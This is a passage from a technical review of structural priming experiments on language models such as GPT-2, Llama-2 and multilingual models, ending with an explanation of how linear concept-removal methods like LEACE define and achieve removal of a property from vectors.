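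A matching prime and its target still have the same sequence of word classes. The sentences about the pilot's pie and the professor's tea, for example, both follow the order determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun. Priming in the core set can therefore show that something more abstract than vocabulary carries over, but what carries over might be only this sequence. Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they use the term "structural" priming rather than "syntactic" priming.

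### Symmetrical, asymmetrical and biased priming

Each alternation yields two priming effects, one for each target structure. Sinclair and colleagues call the result symmetrical if both are positive, asymmetrical if one is positive and the other is close to zero, and biased if one is positive and the other negative. They treat symmetrical priming as evidence of structural priming and asymmetrical priming as partial evidence.

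Biased priming is weak evidence because it can arise without any match between structures. For example, passive primes might raise the probability of whatever comes next, perhaps just because they are two words longer than active primes and give the model more context. Passive targets would then show a positive effect and active targets a negative one, even if the model had no representation of the passive. Sinclair and colleagues compare this to agreement, which nobody would say a model understood if it preferred plural verbs after every subject.

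A simple calculation separates the two influences. Let $m$ be the gain in log probability from a match in structure, and $b$ the gain that a passive prime gives to any target. Then

$$PE(T_{\text{passive}}) = m + b, \qquad PE(T_{\text{active}}) = m - b.$$

If structure played no role, $m$ would be zero and the two effects would be equal and opposite. For example, hypothetical effects of 1.1 for passives and −0.3 for actives would give $m = 0.4$ and $b = 0.7$. A biased result can therefore contain some real structural priming, but finding it requires looking at both effects. The calculation also assumes that the general gain is the same for every target.

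The sum of the two effects is also the closest counterpart to the usual measure in human experiments. When people choose between two forms, researchers take the odds of choosing one form after each prime and compare them as a ratio. The logarithm of this ratio, written with sentence probabilities, is $PE(T_X) + PE(T_Y)$, and the general gain cancels. Sinclair and colleagues consider their separate effects directly comparable with human results because the log probability of a very improbable sentence nearly equals its log odds. This seems too generous, because people choose between two likely forms, and a bias toward one prime would not show up in the human results in the same way.

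### Results on the core set

GPT2-large and GPT2-XL, the two largest versions of GPT-2, showed symmetrical priming on both alternations. The smaller versions showed symmetrical priming for actives and passives, but for datives they showed priming only with double-object targets.

GPT2-large gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime than after the alternative prime in 60.5% of active cases, 81.0% of passive cases, 65.4% of prepositional-object cases and 72.1% of double-object cases. If structure made no difference and neither prime had a general advantage, all four figures would be near 50%. The effect is clear on average, but the passive prime worked better for about two in five active targets. The high figure for passives may be partly due to *by*, the one word that the core set could not avoid repeating in prime and target.

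Larger models did not generally show larger effects. In the smallest DialoGPT, active targets were more probable after a passive prime than after an active one. This bias shrank with size, and DialoGPT-large showed symmetrical priming for actives and passives. On datives, though, a bias toward double objects appeared at the larger size. Extra context can't explain the dative bias, since a double-object sentence is one word shorter than its prepositional version. Because the versions of a model differ in size but not in training data, Sinclair and colleagues conclude that size matters but that its effect also depends on other factors.

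They also tested two LSTMs, which showed no notable priming. Both had been trained on text whose sentences were in random order, so training would not have taught them that one sentence helps to predict the next. People tend to repeat structures, and a model trained on text in its original order can learn this pattern. A model could therefore represent the passive well and still show no priming, if its training didn't teach it that one passive makes another more likely.

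Three masked models, BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, showed biased priming on both alternations. The experimenters scored each sentence by hiding one word at a time and summing the log probabilities of the hidden words. Sinclair and colleagues suspect that these models rely less on the prime because they can use the whole target. For example, when BERT predicts *by* in *An engine is wrapped by a colonel*, the words on both sides already indicate a passive, so the prime adds little information. The result is preliminary, and the masked models also differ from GPT-2 in their training data. Still, much of the work on removing properties uses BERT, and priming provides little independent check on that work.

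### From scoring sentences to writing them

All these results concern the probability of a sentence that the experimenter supplies. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) asked whether priming also affects what a model writes, which is closer to Bock's original experiment. They tested seven models from four families (Phi-2, Gemma 2, EuroLLM and Qwen3), with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. Each model read a prime and then completed a sentence such as *The student sent the*. All seven produced a given dative structure more often after an unrelated prime with that structure than after the alternative dative, a non-dative prime or no prime.

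Pucci and colleagues generated too many completions to label by hand, so they trained a BERT-based classifier to label them. It agreed with human labels in 86% to 90% of cases for the three models they checked. It was better at recognising completions that were not datives than at recognising prepositional datives. For the smaller EuroLLM, half of the completions it labelled as prepositional datives were something else. The general direction of the results is probably reliable, but the exact rates are less so.

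The experiment may also help explain why GPT-2 showed stronger priming for double objects in the earlier study, the reverse of what human experiments usually find, as Jumelet (2024) notes in *Finding Structure in Language Models*. One explanation is that rare structures prime more strongly, as they tend to in people. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025) found this inverse frequency effect in language models in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*. Without a prime, the models in the production experiment produced more prepositional datives than double objects, so the double object is the rarer form for them. If the same holds for GPT-2, its stronger priming for double objects may reflect the same inverse frequency effect seen in people, even though people show stronger priming for the other structure.

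In production, the rarer form had the larger proportional increase, but the prepositional form had the larger absolute increase. Which structure primes more strongly therefore depends partly on how one measures the increase.

### Similar words and repeated words

The core set excludes similar and repeated words so that their effects can't be mistaken for effects of structure. Sinclair and colleagues then reintroduced these words in separate experiments, all on GPT2-large, to find out how structure and meaning interact.

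In one version of the corpus, the prime and target have related words in the same roles, as in *The chief struck the mayor* and *A bishop was beaten by a hero*. The words had to be associates in the human database and close together in a standard set of word vectors. Priming was generally stronger than in the core set, though the increase was smaller for prepositional targets. A similar verb increased priming about as much as similar nouns did. Making all the content words similar increased it further only for double objects. However, just 228 active/passive pairs and 1,648 dative pairs met these conditions.

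Any increase in the probability of *beaten* due to *struck* alone should largely cancel, because the alternative prime, *The mayor was struck by the chief*, also contains *struck*. Similar verbs apparently help more when the structures also match. The model may more readily represent the two sentences as instances of one structure when their verbs are related. Or it may link *beaten* to *struck* and assign higher probability to similar words following in a similar order, which would not require a representation of the passive.

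Repeating words also had a large effect. For every structure, repeating the verb strengthened priming more than repeating one noun or even all the nouns, a pattern similar to the lexical boost in people. When the prime and target shared all their function words (determiners, prepositions and auxiliaries) but no content words, active and double-object targets showed the largest boost of any condition. But in people, function words do not seem to drive structural priming. According to Pucci and colleagues, a later study found that language models are worse at predicting human priming when the prime and target share function words.

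The result for active and double-object targets is puzzling because the only function words in those sentences are determiners. Both primes contain the same number of determiners, so the presence of *the* can't favour the matching prime. Its position might, since the matching prime has *the* in the same places as the target.

To estimate the ceiling for each structure, Sinclair and colleagues used the target itself as the matching prime. The effect was 2.5 for actives, 7.2 for passives, 9.2 for prepositional objects and 10.1 for double objects. No other repetition condition reached these values. Effect sizes should therefore be read relative to each structure's ceiling, since an increase of 1 would be two fifths of the maximum for an active target but only a tenth for a double-object target.

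Testing for priming between languages is another way to limit the vocabulary that prime and target share. *Beetle* (2026), a set of bilingual models, showed priming between Dutch and English genitives (in English, forms like *the nurse's book* and *the book of the nurse*). The effect appeared in models with small and large training corpora, though in one of them it was only marginally significant. Such effects are hard to attribute to repeated English function words.

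### Primes that make no sense

Kodner and Gupta had recommended testing models on grammatical nonsense, and Sinclair and colleagues did something similar with the primes. They gave the verbs in the primes nouns that they cannot normally take, as in *the iron threw the hero to the chocolate*, but kept the targets sensible.

With these primes, the effect turned negative for active and prepositional-object targets and stayed positive, though smaller than in the core set, for passive and double-object targets. Sinclair and colleagues call this asymmetrical, but by their own definitions it is biased priming, because each alternation has one positive and one negative effect. The positive effects are therefore poor evidence that the model matched structures. They may only show that, when the primes are nonsense, passive and double-object primes make any target more probable than their alternatives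 do.

In experiments by Ivanova and others, anomalous sentences, even ones with an invented verb like *the waitress brunks the book to the monk*, primed people about as strongly as normal sentences. Priming therefore seems to depend more on plausibility in GPT2-large than in people.

At least two explanations could account for a weaker priming effect after nonsense sentences. The model may need meaning to work out a sentence's structure. In normal text, the thrower is usually a person and the thing thrown usually isn't, so a model might rely on this to tell the roles apart and lose track of them when an iron throws a hero. Or the model may represent the structure of the nonsense sentence correctly but give it little weight, because nonsense is a poor guide to what comes next.

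A 2018 study of agreement by Gulordava and others gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. It found that recurrent networks could still choose the right verb number in nonsensical sentences, so they could evidently track some grammatical relations without help from meaning. This does not settle the question, because agreement is narrower than the structure of a whole sentence and GPT-2 is a different kind of network. Probing GPT-2's vectors for the roles of *iron* and *hero* would be a more direct test.

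### Distance and number of primes

To measure how quickly priming fades, Sinclair and colleagues put the prime in a four-sentence context with three short intransitive sentences as fillers. In an example from *Probing by Priming* (Jumelet, Sinclair and colleagues, 2022), the prime *A king kills a mayor* comes first, followed by three fillers such as *He can exist* and then the target, *The nurse forgot the chicken*. Priming was strongest when the prime came immediately before the target. At the greatest distance, the effect had fallen sharply for datives but was still fairly high for actives and passives.

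In another experiment, they put between one and five matching primes before the target. The effect rose with every additional prime for all four structures. They compare this to few-shot learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its input. Jumelet and colleagues take the result as evidence of true structural priming, because the primes and the target share only their structure.

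Both experiments have a weakness in their formula. For distance, the effect is

$$\log P(T_X \mid \text{four sentences including } P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y),$$

and for number of primes, the first term has up to five matching primes. In each case, the second term has only one alternative prime and no filler. The two contexts therefore differ in length as well as structure.

This barely affects the comparison between distances, because the context always has four sentences and only the position of the prime changes. But the overall size of the effect may include the effect that three extra sentences would have on any target, so the distance results alone don't establish that priming between actives and passives lasts.

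The number of primes is a bigger problem, because each additional prime also makes the context longer. Five short template sentences with simple nouns and no adjectives make another short, simple sentence more likely. The target's probability would likely rise even if all five had the alternative structure. Subtracting the target's log probability after five alternative primes would remove this effect. Without that comparison, the steady rise shows that the model adapts to its context but not how much of the adaptation is structural.

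Priming in GPT-2 faded with distance, which fits residual activation better than implicit learning. In people, by contrast, Bock and Griffin found lasting priming. GPT-2's weights did not change, so it could not learn anything lasting from the prime.

### Word sequences or phrases

In the core set, a model could match sentences by their sequence of word classes. A linguist would instead describe a double-object sentence as a verb followed by two noun phrases of any length. On this view, *The boss gave the dog a bone* and *The boss gave the old dog from Spain a bone* have the same structure. Their word-class sequences are quite different, however, and the second contains a preposition, as a prepositional dative does.

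Sinclair and colleagues used this difference to test for hierarchy. They made one noun phrase more complex in the prime, the target, or both sentences by adding an adjective, a phrase with *with* or *from*, or both. When both sentences had a complex phrase, the two phrases had different forms. If the model represents a sentence as a hierarchy of phrases, priming should stay about as strong, as experiments on people have found. If it represents only a sequence of word classes, priming should weaken or disappear.

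The result fell between these predictions. All the effects stayed positive, but several were smaller than in the core set. With a complex prime, for instance, the effect was unchanged for active targets but clearly smaller for passive ones. Sinclair and colleagues infer that some of the priming in the core set came from that set's uniform word sequences, and that the model also encodes some degree of hierarchical structure.

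The evidence for hierarchy is modest because at most one noun phrase per sentence was complex, which left long stretches of the original word sequence unchanged. In a passive like *The juice was purchased by the child*, the words from *was* to *by* stay the same however the nouns change. A model that matched short pieces of sentences could therefore still show a smaller but positive priming effect.

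The four-word n-gram model that Kodner and Gupta used as a baseline could not produce these results without further training, because the prime no longer affects its predictions by the fourth word of the target. GPT-2 must retain some information from the prime for longer. But that information could be short word-class patterns, and testing this would require a baseline that retains such patterns from the prime but does not represent phrases.

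Pucci and colleagues' production results offer a little more support. About 63% of the double-object completions and 74% of the prepositional ones were longer and more complex than their primes, so the models were not just copying the prime's sequence of word classes from start to finish.

### How far structure depends on meaning

Sinclair and colleagues conclude that GPT2-large encodes abstract structure, but not fully independently of meaning. The boosts in priming from similar and repeated words are not enough to establish this dependence on meaning. People also show such boosts, and Pickering and Branigan explained the lexical boost by proposing a separate node for each structure, linked to individual verbs. A structure can be represented separately from words and still be easier to reuse when the words recur. The results with nonsense primes are stronger evidence of dependence, but they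 leave open whether the model failed to encode the structure or just made less use of it.

The production experiment has a similar problem. Pucci and colleagues found that models repeated the primed structure more often when the new sentence continued the old one, as when *The man sent the* followed a prime that ended with *a man*. The increase appeared in all seven models for both structures, although for prepositional datives it was not statistically reliable in the larger Gemma model. The coherent continuations also repeated a noun, and Pucci and colleagues say that further work must separate the effects of coherence and repetition.

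Sinclair and colleagues say they do not know whether shared or similar words improve the match with one structural representation or affect the target's probability separately. They also could not determine exactly how plausibility and structure interact, or how the frequency of each structure in the training data shapes the asymmetries. They suggest training different kinds of model on the same text and using probing and related methods to look inside them.

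Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) have begun to study the mechanism in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They gave the 40-layer model Llama-2-13B several dative sentences with the same structure and recorded its representation of the verb in the last one. They averaged these vectors over ten such sequences and added the result to the representation of a different verb in a sentence with no prime. For all 22 verbs they tested, from layer 15 onward, vectors from prepositional contexts raised the model's preference for the prepositional form, and vectors from double-object contexts lowered it. At layer 10, both kinds of vector often shifted the preference in the same direction.

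In this model, a single vector at the verb can carry enough information to reproduce structural priming, even when the verb is new. The vector still holds information about the verb it came from. When Zhou and colleagues edited the vector to change how strongly that verb favours one dative form, the size of the priming effect changed too.

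## How much of priming comes from words rather than structure

The priming effect for a sentence is the sum of the contributions from each word of the target. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair measured these contributions for the dative sentences in Prime-LM. They used eight left-to-right models: GPT2-large and seven models from the Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral families, each with about 7 billion weights. Four of the seven had further training on instructions or dialogue.

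### Where in the sentence priming occurs

If the target $T_X$ consists of the words $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, its priming effect splits into one term for each word:

$$PE(T_X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\log P(w_i \mid P_X, w_1 \ldots w_{i-1}) - \log P(w_i \mid P_Y, w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\Big]$$

The targets *The girl gave the ball to the boy* and *The girl gave the boy the ball* both begin with *The girl gave the*. In the priming effect for the prepositional target, the term for *gave* is its log probability after the prepositional prime minus its log probability after the double-object prime. For the double-object target, the subtraction is reversed. So if *gave* adds 0.3 to one priming effect, it subtracts 0.3 from the other, and the same is true of the other three shared words.

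These words can't show a match in structure, because the two targets are still identical at that point. As above, the effects for an alternation are $m + b$ and $m - b$, where $m$ is the gain from matching structures and $b$ is the gain one prime gives to any target. The shared words contribute only to $b$, so leaving them out changes the difference between the two effects but not their sum.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the priming effects for the two datives ranged from −0.72 to −0.77. Only 26% to 38% of items showed positive priming for both datives, whereas in people both effects are usually positive. The models' share is still higher than one would expect without any structural match. If the two effects followed bell curves centred on zero with the same correlation, only about 12% of items would be positive for both. The imbalance between the two effects favoured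 double objects, and it was smallest in GPT2-large and largest in Llama-2-chat.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair then summed only the terms from the fifth word on, where the targets diverge. For Llama-2-chat, the correlation weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. The shared words therefore explain part of the negative correlation, but the rest must have another cause, such as a prime that continues to raise the probability of any target after the fifth word.

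The fifth word, *ball* or *boy*, already suggests the structure, because one dative names the thing first and the other names the recipient first. Studies of people have found priming at this noun, but in the models, priming there still favoured one structure over the other. The most consistent and balanced priming came one word later, at *to* in the prepositional target and at *the* in the double-object target. Since primes with *for* precede targets with *to* in the core set, the model cannot be repeating the preposition. The model may have picked up a more general expectation that a preposition comes next, though a remembered sequence of word classes would be enough to produce this expectation.

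### Repeated words and surprising primes

When the prime and target shared words, priming was stronger and more balanced in all the models. Repeating a noun made that noun more probable but left the probabilities of the other target words unchanged, as copying would. Repeating a verb also changed the probabilities of the nouns after it, even though those nouns had not appeared in the prime. When the prime had the same verb, the models gave a higher probability to nouns for people right after the verb if the prime was a double-object sentence, and to nouns for things if it was a prepositional one. Repeating the verb apparently brought back information about the roles that follow it.

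Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair estimated how much each factor contributed to priming by fitting one regression for each dative to 30,000 items, half from the core set and half from sets with similar or repeated words. The regressions predicted the priming effect from the fifth word on, so a positive coefficient means stronger priming.

| Factor | Prepositional targets | Double-object targets |
|---|---|---|
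| Same verb in prime and target | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Same determiners | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Same preposition | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Surprisal of the prepositional prime | 0.39 | −0.33 |
| Surprisal of the double-object prime | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| Prime verb's preference for the prepositional form | −0.13 | 0.23 |

Repeated words have the largest coefficients, but comparing them with surprisal is rough because repetition is binary and surprisal is continuous. People also show stronger priming when the verb is repeated, but human studies of datives have not found this for repeated prepositions. The regressions explain only about 26% of the variation for prepositional targets and 23% for double objects. Neither regression had fully converged, so the signs of the coefficients are more reliable than their exact values.

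The bottom half of the table shows an inverse frequency effect. A more surprising prime strengthened priming for its own structure and weakened it for the other. Similarly, a prepositional prime had less effect if its verb usually takes the prepositional form. Most of the dative verbs preferred that form in these models, so most double-object primes used a verb in its less expected structure. This helps explain why priming was stronger for double objects.

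None of the models' verb preferences correlated significantly with those reported for people. So although the models respond to unexpected structures much as people do, they differ from people in which structures are unexpected.

### Copying, shared structure and learning from errors

Copying is the simplest explanation of priming, but it does not fully explain priming in GPT2-large. A transformer can attend to a word in the prime and raise the probability of the same word in the target. If priming were only copying, it would occur only at repeated words and disappear when the prime and target shared none. The core set results rule this out, and copying alone also can't easily explain why a repeated verb affects new nouns. Copying could still account for much of the increase in priming when words are repeated.

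If the model instead has a representation of the double-object structure that both sentences use, priming should occur even when the sentences share no words or are in different languages. The prime would leave this representation active, much as in the residual activation theory of human priming. That theory doesn't explain why an unexpected prime should have a stronger effect, because the amount of residual activation doesn't depend on the verb's preferences.

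Error-driven learning does predict the inverse frequency effect. Suppose a learner expects the structure of the prime with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and adjusts $z$ by one gradient step to make that structure less surprising. Then

$$z' = z + \eta(1 - p),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the learner gave the structure a probability of 0.9, $z$ rises by $0.1\eta$. If it gave the structure a probability of 0.2, $z$ rises by $0.8\eta$, which is eight times as much.

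These explanations are compatible. Error-driven learning determines how strongly a prime changes the model's predictions, but what the model learns could be a general structure, a sequence of word classes or a tendency to use certain words. An inverse frequency effect therefore doesn't show that the model represents structure abstractly.

### Priming as in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt to examples in its input without changing its weights. Zhou and colleagues treat priming as a simple case, in which the task is to produce another sentence with the prime's structure. They used the inverse frequency effect to test whether the model computes something like an error signal while it reads the prime.

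One study adapted the dative sentences from Prime-LM, using 22 verbs and 92,400 prime-target pairs that shared no words. It tested three sizes of GPT-2, three versions of Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-3. In one condition, the researchers trained the model on a single prime and then tested it on the target. This produced the inverse frequency effect, as gradient descent should. In the other condition, they put the prime before the target without updating the weights. The effect appeared to varying degrees and was stronger in larger models.

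Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. They don't claim that it is gradient descent, which is only one kind of error-driven learning. Their argument depends on a premise from psychology, that only an error-driven mechanism can produce the inverse frequency effect.

This premise may not hold for language models. If people repeat surprising structures more often than expected ones, the text they write will contain that pattern, and a model trained to predict the text could learn it without computing an error for each prime. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair take the inverse frequency effect as evidence that models pick up such abstract patterns from human text, and they suggest training on data with a controlled distribution to rule out indirect causes.

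In a later experiment, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added vectors from primed verbs to unprimed sentences in Llama-2-13B. This reproduced ordinary priming but not the inverse frequency effect, which suggests that priming in the model has more than one component. A vector from a verb that prefers the prepositional form pushed the model further toward that form, whichever dative the prime had used, whereas the inverse frequency effect would require a push in the opposite direction.

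Zhou and colleagues also looked for an error signal in these vectors. They defined the error as $e = b_v - s$, where $b_v$ is the verb's preference for the prepositional form, from 0 to 1, and $s$ is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object prime. For example, the error is near −1 when a verb that strongly prefers double objects appears in a prepositional prime. From layer 15 on, changing the vectors along the direction that encoded the error shifted the model's preference as error-driven learning predicts. The same change had no significant effect in earlier layers, although the verb's preference and the prime's structure could already be read from the vectors there.

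The vectors therefore contain information about the error, but adding them to another sentence doesn't make the model use that information as it normally would. Zhou and colleagues compare the added vector to residual activation and suggest that the error-driven part of priming may act more like a temporary change to the model's weights. Their evidence is limited to vectors taken at the verb, and the relevant signal may only appear later, once the next noun or preposition has determined the structure. They also warn that their measure of error largely reflects which structure the prime had.

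### What repeated words do by themselves

Repetition without a change in sentence structure can show how strong copying can be. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) gave 15 models a series of nouns to classify as living or nonliving. Each target noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other trials in between. They measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one.

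In the seven base models, which had no instruction tuning, this difference rose by 5.0 to 6.9 between the first and fourth appearance, and the number of intervening trials had no significant effect. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models showed smaller increases, which tended to fade with more intervening trials. In two of the eight, repetition made the correct answer less likely relative to the incorrect one.

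Most of the base models' improvement came from the earlier answers still in the context. When Ren and Wang replaced these answers with dots, the average increase fell to 0.70, about 15% of its original size. In their second task, the models completed sentences in which the same word was a possible but unlikely ending. After the word had appeared three times, its log probability rose by 2.1 to 4.1 in the base models, making it roughly 8 to 60 times as probable, and by 0.6 to 1.9 in the instruction-tuned models.

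Ren and Wang also identified the attention heads, the separate parts of an attention step, whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted the improvement in the classification task. Disabling the top ten reduced the increase in the base version of Llama 3 from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling random heads left it at 6.12. Disabling the top ten barely affected the instruction-tuned version. Base models thus have a powerful mechanism for retrieving earlier words and what came with them, and any word shared by prime and target could trigger it.

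Structural priming behaves somewhat differently from word repetition. In GPT2-large, the priming effect for datives fell sharply across three short sentences, while repetition had a lasting effect in Ren and Wang's base models. Instruction tuning changed word repetition considerably, but Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair saw no clear difference in structural priming between tuned and untuned models. Both contrasts suggest that structural priming is more than copying, though the comparisons involve different tasks and mostly different models.

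In generated text, words and structure are harder to separate. Pucci and colleagues found that completions with the same structure as the prime also shared more of its words. When the target was unrelated to the prime, Phi-2's completions scored 6.7 for shared word sequences if they matched the prime's structure and 4.3 if they didn't. When the target continued the prime, the scores were 10.1 and 5.1.

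Part of this link may come from the structures themselves. A prepositional completion needs a preposition, so after a prepositional prime it will often repeat *to* or *for*, while a double object has no such word to repeat. The results fit this explanation because the link was stronger for prepositional completions, and less consistent for double objects after unrelated primes. Pucci and colleagues do not claim to know whether repeating the structure leads the model to repeat the words or the other way round.

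### Priming between languages

A prime and target in different languages share few words that a model could copy, so priming between languages tests more directly for a shared representation. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on seven XGLM and PolyLM models with 564 million to 13 billion weights. They used sentences from eight experiments on bilingual people and, for four of those experiments, also swapped prime and target to test the other direction.

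For each prime, they compared the probabilities of two targets. In their example, which uses invented numbers, the prepositional target has a probability of 0.04 after a prepositional prime and the double-object target has 0.01, so the prepositional form's share is $0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80$. After a double-object prime, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, and its share is 0.60. The priming effect is the difference, 0.20. A prime that made both targets more probable by the same factor would not change the shares, so this measure avoids the bias toward one prime that complicates the GPT-2 results.

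The table gives the number of models, out of seven, that showed significant priming in each direction.

| Other language and structure | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, genitive | 7 | 7 |
| Dutch, dative | 6 | 7 |
| Spanish, active/passive | 4 | 6 |
| Greek, active/passive | 5 | 2 |
| Polish, active/passive | 4 | 1 |
| German, dative | 1 | 2 |

Michaelov and colleagues focus on the direction of the effects, because the models' probabilities cannot be directly compared with how often people produce a structure. Among the four XGLM models trained on the same 30 languages, larger ones tended to show larger effects. The results for German may be weak partly because German uses the prepositional dative more restrictively than English. The human effect was also small.

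Testing between languages is useful because priming within one language can appear even when a model has had essentially no chance to learn the grammar. Neither PolyLM model was trained on Greek, yet both showed priming from one Greek passive to another, probably because every Greek passive in the experiment contained *apó*, which corresponds to *by*, and the models could repeat it. Neither model showed priming between Greek and English.

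Four of the XGLM models also showed some priming with Dutch and Polish, although they were not intentionally trained on either language. Copying is a poor explanation for this, because the prime and target were in different languages. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the training text accidentally included some Dutch and Polish. Their lowest estimates were 1.77 million tokens of Dutch and 1.46 million of Polish. That may be enough, since they report that their companion study, *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (2023), found priming after training on fewer than a million tokens of a second language.

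It is unclear what the model has learned by the time this early priming appears. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* points out that priming is more useful as a research tool if it emerges only after a model has learned non-trivial grammar, because similar word order alone might cause earlier priming.

Testing priming across two languages removes most shared words but not shared word order. Dutch and English arrange their datives alike, and this pair gave the clearest results. Priming was much weaker when the target was Polish or Greek, where word order is freer and word endings carry more of the grammar. People can show priming between structures with different word orders, but Michaelov and colleagues think this may not hold for current models. They also suggest that the models may have had too little training in the target languages,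 so the weak effects don't establish that priming in models depends on shared word order.

Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce their positive results even if it represented the Dutch and English passives separately, as long as it had learned that one often follows the other. Writers repeat structures within a language, and a model could learn the same pattern across languages from text that switches between them. Michaelov and colleagues consider this explanation less plausible between languages than within one. Still, the unintended Dutch and Polish in the training data show that researchers often don't know how much mixed text a model has processed.

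### Do the same neurons respond with and without a prime?

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, reduced this problem by training their own bilingual models, 12-layer versions of GPT-2, and filtering out sentences that mixed languages. In the main experiments, English was the second language, and the first was one of 15 languages ranging from German to Japanese. Training lasted 64,000 steps, with English introduced at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. Introducing English later gave the first language more influence and left the model with less English.

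The bilingual models chose between acceptable and unacceptable English sentences from BLiMP, a standard set of 67,000 such pairs. The prime was a machine translation of the acceptable sentence into the model's first language. Issam and colleagues compared these choices with those of a model trained only on English. Positive transfer is the share of pairs that only the bilingual model got right, and negative transfer is the share that only the English-only model got right. Primes from languages with grammar similar to English led to more positive transfer, while primes from distant languages led to more negative transfer.

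The prime here is a translation of the acceptable target, so the two share a meaning, unlike in ordinary structural priming. The translation can convey, for instance, that the subject is singular, which helps the model choose the correct verb. Issam and colleagues tested the role of meaning by replacing the translation with a sentence that illustrated the same grammatical phenomenon in different words. This worked little better than an unrelated sentence, so structure without shared meaning did not reliably produce transfer in these small models. Word order also mattered, because scrambling the translation left positive transfer about the same but increased negative transfer.

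They then looked for neurons that respond to grammar, where a neuron is a single number computed within an attention or feed-forward step. For each grammatical phenomenon, they compared every neuron's activity at the last token of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They selected the 5% that responded most strongly to the acceptable ones, about 3,223 neurons per model. They repeated the procedure with the prime in front of each sentence.

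Without a prime, most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers, peaking in layers 5 to 7. With a prime, the peak moved to layers 10 and 11, so a fairly small fraction of the neurons appeared in both selections. Two independent selections of 5% would share about 161 of the 3,223 neurons by chance. When English entered after 16,000 steps, the overlap was larger for first languages closer to English, with a correlation of −0.86 between overlap and grammatical distance. The correlation weakened to −0.51 when English entered after 48,000 steps, and it was not significant when both languages were present from the start.

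Issam and colleagues tested whether the overlapping neurons mattered by setting those neurons' activity to zero while the model processed primed sentences. Accuracy fell more than twice as much as when they disabled the same number of neurons selected using only the prime. They conclude that routing information through shared English structures reduces interference from the first language.

Both selections used English sentences and differed only in whether the prime was present, so a large overlap shows that the model processes English grammar in much the same way with the prime as without it. The overlap does not by itself show that English and the language of the prime share a representation. A prime in German might disturb this processing less than one in Japanese even if German and English had separate representations.

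The effect of disabling the neurons also has a simpler explanation. Neurons in the overlap passed the test for responding to English grammar under two conditions, while those in the comparison group passed it under only one. This likely makes the overlapping neurons more reliable indicators of grammar, so disabling them should do more damage whether or not the languages share anything.

Issam and colleagues also compared which English neurons the procedure selected in models with different first languages. Across 105 pairs of first languages, models shared more of these neurons when their first languages were grammatically similar. With a prime, the correlation between neuron overlap and grammatical distance reached −0.37, after correcting for the overlap between untrained models. This is modest evidence that the first language influences where a model encodes English grammar, but it doesn't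 show that German and English passives are encoded the same way.

A property in German and another in English could use exactly the same neurons and still have unrelated representations. With two neurons, for example, one property might lie along the direction $(1, 1)$ and the other along $(1, -1)$. Both properties use both neurons, but the directions are perpendicular, so a linear probe could detect either property without detecting the other. Testing whether two languages share a representation requires comparing directions, then changing a direction found in one language to see whether the model's predictions change in the other.

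## Removing a property from a vector

An edit that removes a property from a model's vectors should ideally leave everything else unchanged. Researchers developed most methods for doing this to stop classifiers from using a person's gender or race, so many of the tests involve gender in word vectors or biographies. The same mathematics applies to part of speech or grammatical number.

### What counts as removal

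A property is linearly removed when no linear classifier can predict it from the vectors better than a classifier that ignores them. The strictness of this definition depends on what "better" means. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses accuracy. If 90% of the words are nouns and the rest are verbs, a classifier that always answers "noun" scores 90%, so removal is complete when no linear classifier scores higher than 90%.

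Some information can survive removal by this standard. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for half of the words and −1 for the other half. In the first half, 15% of the words are verbs, in the second 5% are, and the rest are nouns. "Noun" is still the best guess for every word, so no classifier using this coordinate exceeds 90% accuracy. But a probe that outputs probabilities can still use the coordinate, and its average surprisal at the correct label is 0.448 bits, compared with 0.469 bits for a probe that gives every word a 10% chance of being a verb.

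Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, based their definition on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let $h$ be the vector, $z$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. The property is linearly removed if, for all weights $W$ and $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Wh + b, z)] \;\geq\; \min_c \, \mathbb{E}[\ell(c, z)],$$

where $c$ is a fixed set of scores that does not depend on $h$. This must hold for every convex loss, meaning one where the loss at the average of two sets of scores is never more than the average of their losses. The usual training losses are convex, including cross-entropy, which is the surprisal of the correct label.

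### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues proved that a property is linearly removed exactly when all its classes have the same mean vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z = i] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

For grammatical number, this means that the average vector of the singular words equals the average vector of the plural words.

If the two classes have the same mean vector, a linear probe cannot achieve a lower loss than a classifier that ignores the vectors. The probe's average score for the plural words is the score it would give their mean vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over these words is at least the loss at that average score. The same is true of the other class, so replacing every vector with its class mean cannot increase the probe's loss. When the means are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, and the probe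 gives every word the same scores, as a classifier could without using the vectors.

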